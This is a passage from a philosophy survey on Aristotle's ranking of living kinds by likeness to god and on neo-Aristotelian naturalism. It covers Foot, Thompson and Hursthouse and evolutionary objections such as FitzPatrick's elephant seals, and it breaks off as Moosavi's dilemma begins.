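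Baker finds the same contrast in the *Metaphysics*. Aristotle says that people speak of a perfect doctor and a perfect flute-player and, by extension, of a perfect thief or a good swindler. If a kind's own standard were the only one, a thief who never got caught would be good in the same sense as a fine doctor. Aristotle treats calling a thief good as a transferred use of the word, which suggests that some standards are bad. Thieves are not a natural kind, so he does not go as far as saying that a species could be bad, but he does judge standards as well as the things that meet them.

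Aristotle comes closest to naming a common measure of goodness across kinds in *On the Heavens*, where he tries to explain why some heavenly bodies have more complicated movements than others. He says that the best thing of all has its good without acting, that what is next to it reaches the good by a single simple action, and that things farther away need many actions or never reach it. He compares this to physical fitness. One man is fit without any exercise, another needs a short walk, another has to run and wrestle, and some will never be fit however hard they train. Human beings have the widest variety of actions on earth, other animals have fewer, and plants perhaps have only one kind. On his account, anything that cannot reach the best is better off the nearer it comes to it.

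Plants and the outermost heaven both do little, so the number of actions alone cannot determine the order of the series. The heaven reaches its good with one movement, while a plant stops well short of that good. The series is ordered by nearness to the same good, which makes the passage very hard to reconcile with the view that each kind's good is good only for that kind.

Two further texts help to identify that good. In *De Anima* II.4, Aristotle says that all living things strive for a share in the eternal, which mortal creatures get by reproducing. Oaks, dogs and human beings all do this, so the passage gives them a shared end but does not rank them. In Book Lambda of the *Metaphysics*, he describes a god, the unmoved mover, whose whole activity is thinking and which moves the heavens by being the object of their desire. In chapter 10 he asks whether the good of the universe is something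 separate or the order of its parts, and answers that it is probably both, just as an army's good lies in its order and in its general, but more in the general, because the order depends on him. He adds that fish, birds and plants do not all have the same place in the order, but that all things are arranged together with a view to one thing.

### Baker's argument from the unicorn

Baker asks what Aristotle would have to believe for his comparisons between kinds to make sense. His reasoning goes roughly as follows.

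1. Aristotle ranks kinds. Human beings are better than other animals, and the heavenly bodies are better than human beings.
2. He relies on these rankings. A science is better when its objects are better, and that is how he shows that philosophical wisdom surpasses practical wisdom. Philosophical wisdom is not better merely because it benefits people more.
3. Something can serve as a standard for a creature only if it is in some sense the creature's end. We may call an eye defective if it sees badly, because seeing is what eyes are for. We may not call every horse defective for lacking a horn in its forehead, because no horse is on the way to being a unicorn. Nor is a horse better than a cat because it looks more like one.
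4. So if creatures of different kinds can be better or worse than each other, they must have an end in common.
5. The end must be the best thing there is, since anything less could itself be measured against something better. It must also really exist. If it were only an idea in our minds, like the unicorn, creatures would have no real tie to it.
6. Aristotle identifies this best thing with god. But a creature's end has to be something it can achieve, and no horse or human being can become god. The end that all creatures share is therefore likeness to god.
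7. A creature is good to the extent that it is like god, and one kind is better than another if it is more like god.

Baker claims that Aristotle needs such a being if his ranking of people above fish is to fit with the rest of his philosophy, not that anyone who believes people are better than fish must also believe in one. His conclusion also depends on Aristotle being entitled to his rankings, and a reader who denies this could keep the kind-relative view.

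Sarah Broadie, Jacques Brunschwig and Enrico Berti have objected that god cannot be an end for other things, since an end must be achievable. Baker replies with the case of a man who is incurably ill. He cannot become healthy, but he still aims at the healthiest state available to him, and that state is worth having only because it resembles health. So health is his aim in one sense but not in another.

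The other difficulty is with Baker's view that "good" works as "healthy" does. A body is healthy in the primary sense, food is healthy because it produces health in the body, and urine is healthy because it is a sign of health. Shields and others hold that explaining any secondary use of such a word requires mentioning the primary one. Nobody can explain what healthy food is without mentioning healthy bodies, but it seems possible to understand what makes a good horse without thinking of god. Baker admits that his proposal fails if this requirement is right. He suggests a looser one, that the goodness of a horse should *entail* the goodness of god and not the other way round, but he says only that this is perhaps a possible reading of Aristotle.

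The third step is the most open to question. Aristotle may have ranked human beings above horses simply because they have more powers, without relying on a shared end. But a passage in *Generation of Animals* supports Baker. Aristotle says there that living is better than not living and that soul is better than body, and he introduces these comparisons by saying that what is noble and divine is the cause of the better in things that can be better or worse. He therefore connects the ranking with god, though he never states Baker's argument.

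In Book IX of the *Nicomachean Ethics*, Aristotle says that living is good in itself because it is definite, but he excludes lives that are vicious, corrupt or full of pain because they are indefinite. Baker takes this to mean that badness is a lack, as blindness is the lack of sight in a creature that should have it. We learn what a kind is like from its best members, so wicked people do not show that human nature is bad. Vice is a failure to reach virtue, which is an end of human nature.

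### Ranking without subordination

Comay del Junco agrees that god is the common measure, but she is more concerned with what kind of ranking this produces, and she distinguishes three kinds.

- **Subordination.** One thing exists for the sake of another and is therefore lower, as shipbuilding is for the sake of ships. Applied to nature, this gives the traditional ladder on which plants exist for animals and animals for human beings.
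- **A common end.** Two crafts may aim at exactly the same sort of ship, and one may regularly build better ships than the other. It is then the better craft, although the worse one does not exist to serve it.
- **Parallel ends.** A brilliant jazz guitarist may be a better musician than a merely competent clarinettist, although playing the guitar is not better than playing the clarinet. Each comes more or less close to a standard of his or her own.

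Parallel ends let us say that this cat is a better cat than that dog is a dog, but not whether cats are better than dogs, and Aristotle ranks whole kinds. Subordination would rank kinds, but it conflicts with his habit of explaining each animal by its own good. Comay del Junco therefore attributes to him a ranking by common end. On this reading, plants, animals, human beings and stars all approximate to god's activity, each by living its own sort of life, and some lives come closer than others. God serves as a standard, as health does for a doctor deciding on a treatment, and does not benefit from any of this.

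She also answers the argument about "sharp". Aristotle denies that things are comparable when they share only a name, but she argues that comparison is possible with words such as "healthy", whose senses differ but all refer back to one thing. In the *Protrepticus*, an early work, Aristotle calls health more of a good than the things that produce it, although the two are not good in the same sense. The main evidence against her is a sentence in *Physics* VII.4, which survives in two versions. In one, things are comparable only if the word has the same meaning for both, while in the other they are comparable unless its meanings are unrelated. Comay del Junco worked with the stricter version in 2020 and argued for the looser one in 2022, partly because Aristotle questions the looser rule a few lines later as if he had just stated it.

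In her account, Aristotle compares only broad classes. He places human beings above other animals because they have reason, which is a different power rather than a better version of one animals have, but he does not place gorillas above goldfish. This seems too simple, because in *Generation of Animals* he calls hotter animals more perfect and ranks animals by how complete their young are at birth, from those that bear live young down to insects. He may not, however, have thought of these rankings as measuring likeness to god.

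### Plants for animals, animals for people

The obvious objection to Comay del Junco comes from *Politics* I.8, where Aristotle argues that some property is natural. He observes that nature provides food for newborn animals, either inside the egg or as milk, and infers that it also provides for grown ones. He says that plants exist for the sake of animals, and that other animals exist for the sake of human beings, the tame ones for work and food, and most of the wild ones for food, clothing and tools. Since nature makes nothing incomplete or in vain, he concludes, it must have made them all for people. He then treats hunting as a part of warfare, to be used against wild beasts and against people who are born to be ruled but refuse.

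In a 1991 article, David Sedley argues that Aristotle means what he says in the passage. Some scholars think Aristotle is only reporting an opinion without endorsing it, but Sedley replies that Aristotle gives an argument for it. A mother's milk exists by nature to feed her young. When the milk runs out, grass and meat do the same job, so there is no reason to deny that this is their natural function too.

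Comay del Junco concedes that Aristotle meant what he wrote but disputes the inference. Milk comes from the same species as the infant it feeds and fits his definition of nature as a source of change within the thing itself, but grass and meat do not fit it. A calf has a natural tendency to become a cow or a bull but not to become veal, which takes a farmer and a butcher. In the *Physics* Aristotle says that craft completes what nature cannot finish, and she thinks that farming and cooking belong there. His remark in *Physics* II.2 that people use everything *as if* it existed for their sake would also support her argument, though she does not cite it. She knows of only one clear case in his biology where a part of one animal serves other species. Aristotle says that sharks have their mouths underneath, which gives their prey a chance to escape, but he adds that this also keeps the sharks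 from overeating.

Sedley has a possible reply to this objection. He and Mohan Matthen hold that, for Aristotle, the universe has a nature of its own, as *Teleology across natures* explains. If so, grass that feeds a cow is outside the cow but inside the larger whole, and the whole could be the source of the fit between them. The comparison with an army in *Metaphysics* Lambda gives this idea some support. But *Besser nach Maßgabe der Substanz des jeweiligen Gegenstandes* (2017) raises a doubt about what a global nature would explain. Grass and cows maintain the fit between them just by living as grass and cows do. That leaves only the question of why the fit exists at all, and it is unclear what that question means unless someone or something once set it up, which is hard to square with Aristotle's view that the world had no beginning.

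Lauzon takes a middle position, on which a creature's own development is central to Aristotle's explanations but not the whole of them. A sheep could then have its own life as its end and also, secondarily, exist for the shepherd. This may be the fairest account of what Aristotle believed, since he deliberately argues in *Politics* I.8 that animals exist for people. Still, his reasons for ranking human beings above sheep do not depend on that claim. He also ranks the stars above human beings without suggesting that people exist for the stars to use.

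### What follows for the charge of relativism

If Gotthelf and those who share his view are right, the good of a fish or a human being is a relational fact, like chocolate's being poisonous to dogs. Among human beings, the good person is still the measure, but nobody could sensibly say that one kind's good is better than another's. If a species flourished by murder, people could say that its members were dangerous to them and that murder was bad for human beings, but not that the species had a bad nature. The charge of relativism is strongest against this version of Aristotle.

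On Baker's reading, Aristotle holds that human virtue is absolutely good, that some ends, like a thief's, are only apparent, and that badness is always a lack. He could then deny that any nature has vice as its end, in which case the imagined murderous species could not exist. But this assumes that a readiness to murder would be a lack in those creatures, as it is in us. A critic who presses the charge of relativism will ask what they lack, since they have everything their own nature calls for. Aristotle would have to reply that they fall short of likeness to god.

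Ranking kinds by their likeness to god is a weak reply because of how Aristotle describes god. In Book X of the *Nicomachean Ethics* he finds it absurd to imagine the gods making contracts, returning deposits, or being brave or generous, and he concludes that their activity is contemplation. A species that studied astronomy and committed murder might therefore resemble god more closely than honest farmers do. A low rank also doesn't make a creature's acts wrong, since a hawk ranks below a human being and does no wrong by killing a dove. Comay del Junco takes a similar view of human conduct. She thinks that the ranking belongs to Aristotle's theory of the universe, and that what people may do to other creatures depends on what a good human life is like. Likeness to God could give Christian philosophers a stronger reply, because they thought of God as just and loving.

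## The modern view that each form of life sets its own standard

Many philosophers today have taken up Aristotle's idea that a creature's kind sets the standard for judging it, though few would rank kinds by their likeness to god. Elizabeth Anscombe began the revival in 1958 with "Modern Moral Philosophy". She argued that philosophers still talked of moral obligation though most no longer believed in the divine lawgiver who had made sense of it, and that they would do better to ask whether an act was unjust or cowardly. Near the end she suggested that the standard for such judgements might come from the species. Just as a human being has a certain number of teeth, which is not the average number that people have, perhaps the human species, considered as one that thinks and chooses, "has" certain virtues.

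Anscombe's husband, Peter Geach, had already argued that the standard for "good" depends on the noun it describes. Philippa Foot, Anscombe's colleague at Oxford, combined the two ideas in *Natural Goodness* (2001), with help from her student Michael Thompson. Rosalind Hursthouse had published her own version in *On Virtue Ethics* (1999). The view does not depend on religious belief. Anscombe and Geach were Roman Catholics, while Foot, whom Baggini interviewed in *The Natural*, called herself a "card-carrying atheist".

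### The umbrella jelly

Anscombe's remark that human beings have 32 teeth needs explaining, because so many of them do not. Thompson explains it in *Apprehending Human Form* (2004) with an invented animal. An expert on jellyfish finds a strange specimen on a distant reef, with too many mouths, very short tentacles and a thin bell that spreads over the rest like an umbrella. The expert takes it for a cross jelly, a familiar species, stunted by pollution. But the reef is full of these animals, and so is another reef many miles away, out of reach of the same pollution. The expert decides that this is a new species and names it the umbrella jelly. The name makes five forms of judgement possible.

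- **A.** "This is an umbrella jelly." The expert assigns an individual to its life form, which is Thompson's term for a kind of living thing.
- **B.** "The umbrella jelly has 144 tentacles." This is a natural-history judgement, a statement of how the kind lives. Another is that the umbrella jelly begins as an egg, becomes a polyp and then becomes a medusa, the swimming adult.
- **C.** "This jelly is pushing itself upwards." The expert describes what is going on in one animal now.
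- **D.** "This jelly is defective, because it has lost a tentacle." The expert judges one animal's natural goodness or natural defect.
- **E.** "An umbrella jelly is defective if it is missing a tentacle." The expert states the general standard.

Thompson thinks that even the plainest description of an individual living thing, form C, already relies on some idea of its kind, so the expert cannot start with such descriptions alone and build the other forms out of them. The expert may dissect a jelly that has never bred and correctly identify its reproductive organs, though nothing in that animal's history connects them with reproduction. Similarly, an amoeba that divides has reproduced, but when a cell in a person's skin divides in much the same way, the person has only grown or healed.

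Lockhart and Lott (2024), in *Are life forms real?*, argue that anyone who recognizes a living thing is already thinking of it, at least vaguely, as a member of some life form. To think of something as alive is to think of it as digesting, hunting, reproducing or the like. The physics and chemistry involved do not settle which of these it is doing, since that depends on how creatures of its kind live. Tim Lewens, a philosopher of biology, replies that even if people must think in this way, it does not follow that life forms really exist, since people may be projecting them onto nature. Lockhart and Lott defend the view that life forms are real, but their argument about how people must think does not by itself establish this.

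### Why 144 is not a statistic

Umbrella jellies presumably lose tentacles to predators and accidents, so the average number is probably never 144. The expert will also write that the umbrella jelly lays hundreds of eggs, and that the egg becomes a polyp and then a medusa. Hardly any eggs do this. Thompson points out that if even a sizeable share of them had, the seas would have filled with jelly within a few generations. Thompson's earlier essay *The Representation of Life* (1995) gives the real example of the mayfly, which breeds shortly before it dies, though most mayflies die long before they breed.

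Natural-history judgements can also be combined in a way that statistical generalisations cannot. If the cat has four legs and the cat has two eyes, then the cat has four legs and two eyes. But suppose that each of the 144 tentacles is intact in 99 per cent of umbrella jellies, and that each is lost independently. Most jellies then have any given tentacle, but only about 24 per cent have them all. Anyone who combines enough true natural-history judgements will therefore describe an animal more perfect than any that has ever lived.

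Thompson objects to reading "the umbrella jelly has 144 tentacles" as "umbrella jellies have 144 tentacles when nothing interferes," because we still need to know what counts as interference. Bobcat cubs starve if their mother leaves them and grow up if she nurses them, but nobody thinks her nursing interferes with their natural development. Caterpillars, however, fend for themselves from the start. To tell the two cases apart, an observer has to know how bobcats and caterpillars live, which is what the phrase "when nothing interferes" was supposed to explain.

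Thompson also denies that the sentence is a disguised "ought". He thinks field guides contain plain facts, as they seem to, and he gives a rule for deriving a standard from them. From "the S is F" and "this S is not F", we may infer "this S is defective in that it is not F". A jelly with 143 tentacles is therefore defective in that respect. He compares this with a similar rule on which anything that differs from most of its kind is odd. He says the habits of the majority have "Not much, really" to do with the individual, but the life of its kind has "Everything" to do with it, because nobody could have described the individual without the kind. The expert's first specimen was not deformed, and only looked so to someone who thought it was a cross jelly.

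As Thompson states it, the rule counts some harmless differences as defects. Foot pointed out that a blue tit without the usual round blue patch on its head may get along perfectly well and so has no defect. She therefore counted only features that play a part in the life of the kind. In plants and nonhuman animals, she wrote, this always has to do with staying alive or reproducing. Lockhart and Lott suspect that the blue patch does not belong in the bird's natural history at all, in Thompson's sense. On either view, we must decide what matters in a creature's way of life before we can list its defects.

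Lewens complains that it is unclear what makes one natural-history judgement true and a rival one false. Lockhart and Lott reply that the theory describes only the form of such judgements, and that biologists supply the content by observing organisms. This is a fair answer for armadillos, but it helps less with people, who have both kept and broken promises throughout recorded history. If natural-history judgements are not statistics, counting the promises people keep will not show whether keeping them belongs to human life, so Foot needed another kind of argument.

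### From oak roots to promises

Foot told Baggini that her moral philosophy began with the photographs and films of the Nazi camps at Belsen and Birkenau. Many philosophers then held that moral judgements express the speaker's attitudes. She was certain that there was more than that to say against the Nazis, but it took her decades to find an alternative. In *Philippa Foot*, an interview with Rick Lewis, she recalled opening a lecture by saying that moral philosophy should begin with plants.

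An oak is tall and heavy and, unlike a creeping plant, has to stand upright to live. It therefore needs deep, sturdy roots, and an oak with shallow roots is defective even if a landowner hopes it will fall and improve the view. Whether an oak's roots are good depends on what oaks need, whereas whether a vacuum cleaner is good depends on the people who use it.

The same kind of judgement extends to animal behaviour. Foot says that a hedgehog that ran from a predator would be defective, and so would a deer that made itself as small as possible, even if it happened to survive. Wolves hunt in packs, and Allodi (2019), in *Neo-Aristotelian Naturalism and the Analogy between Moral Judgments...*, describes Foot's example of a wolf that eats but takes no part in the hunt. This wolf is defective, although it may be fatter and less battered than the others. The example prepares the way for an account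 of justice, because the wolf fails the pack, and its defect need not harm the wolf itself.

Foot's human example is promising, which she borrowed from Anscombe. People constantly need others to do things in the future, and they cannot always secure this by force or affection. Dying parents, for example, may want to be sure that someone will bring up their children. Promises make this possible, but only among people who treat having promised as a reason to act. Foot concludes that someone who breaks promises lightly is defective as a human being, just as the free-riding wolf is defective as a wolf. She applies this even where a broken promise would hurt nobody. The explorer Miklouho-Maclay had promised a servant who feared cameras never to photograph him. Maclay was once tempted to do so while the man slept, but he kept his word. The practice of promising would have survived the photograph,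 but the servant, like people in general, needed someone who would keep his word even when nobody could check.

Acting virtuously can harm the virtuous person. Geach wrote in *The Virtues* (1977) that people need virtues as bees need stings. A honeybee that stings a mammal usually dies of it, but bees need stings because their way of life depends on them. Similarly, a person may die through being brave or just, but human beings still need courage and justice. Geach thus gives up the claim that each virtuous act benefits the person who does it, which Aristotle's account of courage had already made hard to believe. The difficulty is that "need" now applies to the kind, and a person, unlike a bee, can ask why the needs of human beings in general should matter more than staying alive.

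Foot's answer depends on what she calls the "sea change" that reason brings. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Philippa Foot* (2018) quotes her remark that animals go for the good thing they see, while "human beings go for what they see as good". Because people act on reasons, others can judge how well they do it. In *The Grammar of Goodness in Foot's Ethical Naturalism* (2018), Hursthouse explains that Foot treats practical reason as a faculty like sight, which can work well or badly. A person with good practical reason notices that smoking will kill her and treats that as a reason to stop. She also notices that a child is hungry and treats that as a reason to feed it. Vice is a defect in this faculty and in the will, and people can blame each other for it, though not for short sight.

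This reversed Foot's 1972 view that a man who sees no reason to be moral is a villain but need not be irrational. In her last essay she discussed a farm boy from the Sudetenland whom the Nazis condemned to death because he refused to join the SS. He wanted to live, and his death did not serve his interests. She was surer that he chose rationally than she was of any theory of rationality, so she would reject a theory that cast doubt on his choice.

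Baggini notes that a person could agree that children are helpless and still see no reason to help them, without making a logical mistake. Foot would accept this, but she claims that such a person reasons badly, like a teenager who says he doesn't care about lung cancer. The comparison works well against people who think that only present desires supply reasons, since few of them would defend the teenager. It works less well against an egoist, who thinks the teenager is foolish because he neglects his own interests.

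### Hursthouse's four ends

Foot mostly argues from one example at a time, while Hursthouse tries to say in general what makes a living thing a good one of its kind. Settegast, in *Good Reasons and Natural Ends*, follows her as she builds the list of ends from simple creatures to complex ones. People judge a plant's parts and operations, such as its roots and its taking in of water, by whether they serve the plant's survival and the continuance of its species. Animals also act and have desires and feelings, so they have a third end, the enjoyment and freedom from pain that are characteristic of their kind. Social animals have a fourth, the good functioning of the group, which functions well when it helps its members achieve the other three.

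A wolf or pack-living dog meets the four ends when it has the sound teeth and good digestion to stay alive, breeds and then feeds and guards its young, enjoys eating and play without being in constant pain, and hunts and lives with its pack. Each end also limits what the others require. A wolf that never came within reach of an elk's hooves might live longer, but if all wolves did this the pack would starve, so a wolf should be less cautious than would be safest for it. Hursthouse admits that there may be no answer to whether a particular wolf is good overall. Moral Apologetics' *John Hare's God's Command, Section 4.4.2, "Good Roots and Good Wolves"* reports a further concession, that even a perfectly endowed creature can live badly in bad circumstances.

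Human beings are social animals too, and Hursthouse gives them the same four ends. Unlike Aristotle, she does not add contemplation as a fifth, nor does she add preparing the soul for an afterlife. Because humans can reason, she also evaluates the actions they do for reasons. A character trait is a virtue if it makes someone a good human being with respect to the four ends. Courage qualifies because people need it to defend themselves, their children and their neighbours. Honesty qualifies because lies destroy the trust that friendship requires, and because liars tend to be found out and have to keep watching their words. The test can also count against a trait that many people admire. Hursthouse doubts that completely impersonal benevolence, which gives one's own children and friends no special weight, would be a virtue in human beings, because people bring up children and hold communities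 together through attachments to particular people.

Reason also changes how natural ends bear on a life. Wolves live as they do by nature, but people can look at any way of living and ask whether to change it. So there is no list of typical human habits comparable to the wolf's. Hursthouse says that what is characteristic of human beings is a "rational way" of going on, which is "any way that we can rightly see as good". Even if most people lived badly, their habits would not set the standard. Physical health doesn't count in this judgement either. A wolf with a missing leg is defective as a wolf, but someone who has lost a leg is no worse as a human being in the ethical sense. Christoph Halbig objects that this breaks the continuity with other living things that the theory relies on. Settegast replies that the standards for plants, wolves and people only ever had a family resemblance, and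 that animals differ from plants here as well.

The harder question is whether the four ends still constrain reason. If "rightly" means "in a way that serves the four ends", they do. If it means only "for good reasons", they may not. Hursthouse says that they substantially constrain what can count as a virtue, and this claim leads to the charge that she has turned ethics into biology.

### Does ethics become biology?

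Some people would accept the charge of relativism. Internet Infidels' *Neo-Aristotelian Ethical Naturalism* (2026) bases ethics openly on biology and draws on a list of twenty things that people everywhere find rewarding, including parental care, health, social rank and wealth. On this view, moral rules are instructions for getting such goods if one wants them, and the essay concedes that there is little to say to someone who does not. It also takes the good to be the well-being of all sentient creatures, so ethics is no longer limited to the human species. Foot, Thompson and Hursthouse wanted to avoid all of these conclusions.

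Julia Annas, a scholar of ancient ethics, questions this view by applying its reasoning about wolves to women, as Allodi reports. Reproduction is part of human life and weighs more heavily on women than on men, so it seems to follow that women's lives should be narrower and that a woman who refuses this is defective. No one in the debate accepts that conclusion. Foot says that being unable to have children is a defect but choosing not to have them isn't, "because human good is not the same as plant or animal good". Annas would agree, but her point is that we judge human lives by reason and biology supplies only the material for that judgment, so comparing people with wolves contributes little.

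Hursthouse replies that she never meant to derive ethics from a neutral description of human beings. She compares ethical reasoning to repairing a ship at sea, an image from the philosopher Otto Neurath. People test one ethical belief against others, without a standpoint outside them all. But Allodi points out that she also calls judgements about plants and animals scientific, because botany and zoology are sciences. If so, either ethical judgements are scientific too, or they are less like judgements about wolves than she suggests.

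Settegast defends the four ends by claiming that they are part of what makes ethical argument intelligible, so nobody who argues about how to live can do without them. This would answer David Copp, David Sobel and Halbig, who ask why creatures that can choose their aims should be bound by these four. But the claim seems too strong, because other people can follow the argument of an ascetic who thinks pleasure worthless, even if he is wrong.

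The complaint assumes that people can learn about the human life form only by observing human beings, and Thompson disputes this. Someone who gets up to put a camera away upstairs knows what she is doing before there is much to observe, and she does not learn that she is hungry by watching herself. Unlike a scar, hunger and deliberate action are possible for an individual only if its life form includes the capacity for them, just as no one can do long division without knowing arithmetic. By reflecting on her own case, she can therefore learn that hunger, thought and deliberate action belong to human life. A Martian with a telescope might learn the same facts by observation, so there would be "two forms of knowledge, but not two things known". Thompson suggests that people may know in a similar way, from within, what good practical reasoning is in a human being. Ethics would then be about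 the human life form without being a branch of biology.

The argument shows that some knowledge of the human form is not biological, but its examples are hunger, thought and action, which the just and the unjust share. Thompson claims only to have made an opening, "however narrow it may be", for the view that moral knowledge is of this kind. Eckert (2025) defends this tradition as the right sort of naturalism for Aristotelian ethics, but accepts that the whole project depends on its conception of human nature. Allodi thinks that Thompson's version avoids Annas's objection but leaves two questions open. One is what the likeness between moral judgements and judgements about wolves rests on, if not scientific facts. The other is how objective such judgements are if people do not test them as scientists do.

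The theologian John Hare objects, according to Moral Apologetics, that Hursthouse's four ends cannot show why some dispositions to pursue them are good and others are not. A criminal clan, for example, might survive, raise many children, enjoy itself and hold together well. Hursthouse could reply that the clan's victims also belong to the social group, but she would need a reason for defining the group so broadly, which wolves do not do.

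Thompson admits that his theory leaves much undecided. In Plato's *Gorgias*, Callicles argues that ordinary justice is a convention by which the weak tame the strong. Thompson says that Callicles could accept all five forms of judgement and still maintain that a just person is a stunted specimen, like a bonsai tree. Callicles and Foot would then disagree about which kind of upbringing damages a human being. Thompson thinks that people can settle this only by using their own judgements about what makes sense and what counts as a reason, and that those judgements come from their own upbringing.

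## The objection that evolved species have no natural ends

When Thompson imagines Callicles and Foot disagreeing about which upbringing damages a human being, he assumes that there is a human form for them to disagree about. Aristotle could assume that every kind has a form, since he believed that dogs and people had always existed. Biologists since Darwin have held that species branch off from other species, vary at every stage and usually die out. Some philosophers conclude that neither dogs nor human beings have natures. Others allow that living things have functions, but think that evolution has given those functions an end that nobody would want to base an ethics on.

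### Species without essences

Every atom of gold has 79 protons, nothing else does, and this explains why gold behaves as it does. Philosophers call such a feature an essence. David Hull, a philosopher of biology, argued in "On Human Nature" (1986) that species have no essences. Because genes mutate and are reshuffled, almost any trait will be missing from some members of a species, and closely related species share most of their traits. Blood group A, for example, is absent in many people and present in some other apes. Even if some trait did belong to all human beings and to nothing else, that would be a temporary accident, because the next mutation could remove it from a child who would still be human because of its parents. Machery, in *Plea for human nature*, quotes Hull's complaint that philosophers keep trying to show that people are all essentially the same, when they might better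 explain why human rights should depend on this sameness.

Hull's argument works against anyone who identifies a nature with traits that every member has, but Foot and Thompson do not do this. *Foot's Grammar of Goodness* gives the example that the Asian elephant has four legs, which would still be true if every living elephant had lost a leg to disease. Odenbaugh (2017), in *Nothing in ethics makes sense except in the light of evolution?*, rejects Foot's approach on other grounds but agrees that what it says about species does not conflict with evolutionary biology.

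Variation within a species is harder to reconcile with a single natural end when it is orderly. Male side-blotched lizards, for example, come in three types. Orange-throated males hold large territories with several females, blue-throated males guard smaller territories closely, and yellow-throated males, which look like females, slip into the large territories and mate there. Each type does well against one of the others, so all three persist. No single description of how the male gets a mate fits the whole species, and a yellow-throated male is not a failed orange-throated one. Land (2019), in *Function and Goodness in the Work of Philippa Foot*, reports that Chrisoula Andreou raised this kind of objection to Foot, arguing that a species may have several naturally sound types.

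A defender can write a longer natural history that describes each sound type within a species, just as any account of the honeybee has to mention queens, workers and drones. This reply is awkward for human beings. Alasdair MacIntyre suggested that promising might work as well, or even better, if a small number of people broke their promises. Cheats would then look like one more sound type. Foot would class the cheat with the wolf that eats without hunting, but she needs a reason for not classing him with the yellow-throated lizard, which is a sound type of its species. She cannot get that reason from counting cheats or measuring how well they do.

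Several philosophers of biology have tried to say what a species' nature could be after Darwin. Machery takes human nature to be the traits that people tend to have because of how their species evolved. Walking on two legs qualifies, although some people cannot walk, and so would an ugly trait with the right history. Others treat a species as a cluster of similarities held together by interbreeding and shared development. Ereshefsky and Matthen (2005), in *Taxonomy, Polymorphism, and History*, object that this approach does not account well for lasting differences within a species. They prefer to explain the whole spread of traits in a population by selection and ancestry. Devitt (2023), in *Biological Essentialism*, comes closest to Aristotle, defending essences that lie partly inside organisms but evolve.

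Any of these proposals would give a dog a nature of some sort, but none gives it an end, because genes and typical traits can explain how a dog lives without making that life good for the dog. The objection from functions concerns this difference between explaining a life and making it good.

### The elephant seals

The American philosopher William FitzPatrick asks what kind of end evolution could have given an animal, and one of his main cases is the elephant seal. Jessica Johnson writes in *Behavior Brief* that each female southern elephant seal returns to the beach where she was born, has her pup there and mates again before going back to sea. The males come ashore a few weeks earlier and fight for territory and a harem. Females gain strong mates that keep other males away, but they are sometimes caught in the fighting.

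FitzPatrick's book *Teleology and the Norms of Nature* (2000) concentrates on the males. Females refuse any male but the dominant one, so a male that wins his fights may father many pups, while one that avoids fighting will probably father none. Genes that incline males to fight have therefore spread in place of rival versions. The effect of fighting on breeding explains why males fight today, so the fighting is no accident. It also injures males and sometimes kills them.

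In *From Biological Functions to Natural Goodness*, Moosavi explains FitzPatrick's argument against Foot, who holds that the function of a part or habit is what it contributes to the creature's flourishing. The seals' fighting clearly has a function, yet FitzPatrick thinks it does nothing for the seal's welfare in any plausible sense. He concludes that a function is a non-accidental contribution to copying the creature's genes. A part or habit with a function often benefits the creature too, as good eyesight does, but only because animals that see well leave more descendants.

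FitzPatrick thinks that traits can still have functions after Darwin. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Evolutionary Biology and Appeals to Natural Teleology in Ethics*, he points out that a heart both pumps blood and makes a noise, but only the pumping is its function. The noise may be useful to a doctor, but it did not help hearts to spread. He argues that saying what a trait is for, and not merely what it happens to do, requires a history of why it spread. In every case, that history points to the spread of genes.

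According to Land, FitzPatrick also answers those who would add a second kind of function that aims at welfare. They would need a trait whose function is to benefit the animal rather than to spread its genes, and he doubts that there are any. Someone may still care about a seal's welfare, but then the standard reflects that person's interests and not the seal's nature. Robert Adams wrote that success in spreading genes has "no plausibility as a measure of ethical virtue".

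Seals at least fight over offspring, which look like a good of theirs. In FitzPatrick's other case, the struggle between queen and workers over the sex ratio in ant colonies, there isn't even an apparent good of this kind. Female ants come from fertilized eggs and males from unfertilized ones. If the queen has mated only once, her daughters share on average three quarters of their genes with each other but only a quarter with their brothers, while the queen is equally related to her sons and daughters. The workers' genes therefore spread best if the colony puts three times as much food into young queens as into males, and the queen's genes spread best if it divides the food equally. Moosavi finds this case more compelling than the seals because the struggle has an evolutionary function but doesn't increase the number of offspring that any ant, or the colony, produces.

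### Lott's reply

Lott (2012), in *Have Elephant Seals Refuted Aristotle?*, denies that an evolutionary account threatens Foot's view or could replace it. Land describes the argument in detail. Lott thinks that FitzPatrick has compared the seal's life with a pleasanter one, such as that of a seal that won its mates by singing and perhaps suffered less. But neo-Aristotelians treat a kind's way of life as the standard of what is good for it, and none of them claims that it is good by comparison with other lives the kind might have had. A male elephant seal lives by fighting for a harem and fathering pups, so fighting is part of his flourishing even when it hurts, and a male that could not fight would be defective. Most males never father a pup, but this is no more an objection than the fact that many mayflies die before breeding.

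Lott also answers the claim that only a history of selection can separate functions from lucky benefits. Holding birds' nests is a function of a tree's branches if the tree depends on the birds' droppings to feed its roots, but not if the birds do nothing for the tree. We can tell these cases apart by knowing how the tree lives, without knowing how it evolved. Similarly, a hunter might spare a tiger because its face reminds him of his mother, but frightening or charming hunters is not part of how tigers live.

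Land objects that the tiger is too easy a case, since the benefit is a freak event. A harder example, which FitzPatrick takes from Andrew Woodfield, is an animal whose rumbling stomach scares off predators. If this happened regularly, Lott would have to decide whether rumbling belonged to the animal's way of life, and it is not obvious how he could. FitzPatrick has much the same problem, because he allows that a sea turtle's tail could have the function of protecting its eggs even if selection had favoured the tail only for swimming. He too needs a way to tell a new function from a mere benefit.

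Lott's reply succeeds for the seals, because Aristotle and Foot always counted reproduction among the ends of animals. But it has a drawback, which is clear in the case of the ants. Lott could say that struggling over the sex ratio is simply how these ants live. If every settled habit belongs to a creature's flourishing because creatures of that kind have it, however, then "flourishing" no longer implies that the creature is well off. This may not matter for ants, but Foot needs the flourishing of human beings to be something that a person could care about.

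### Moosavi's dilemma

Moosavi, in *Neo-Aristotelian Naturalism and the Evolutionary Objection*, argues that the dispute over seals and the one over human beings are really the same dispute. Foot holds both that natural goodness is part of the natural world and that moral virtue is natural goodness in human beings. Either claim is easy to defend if one gives up the other.

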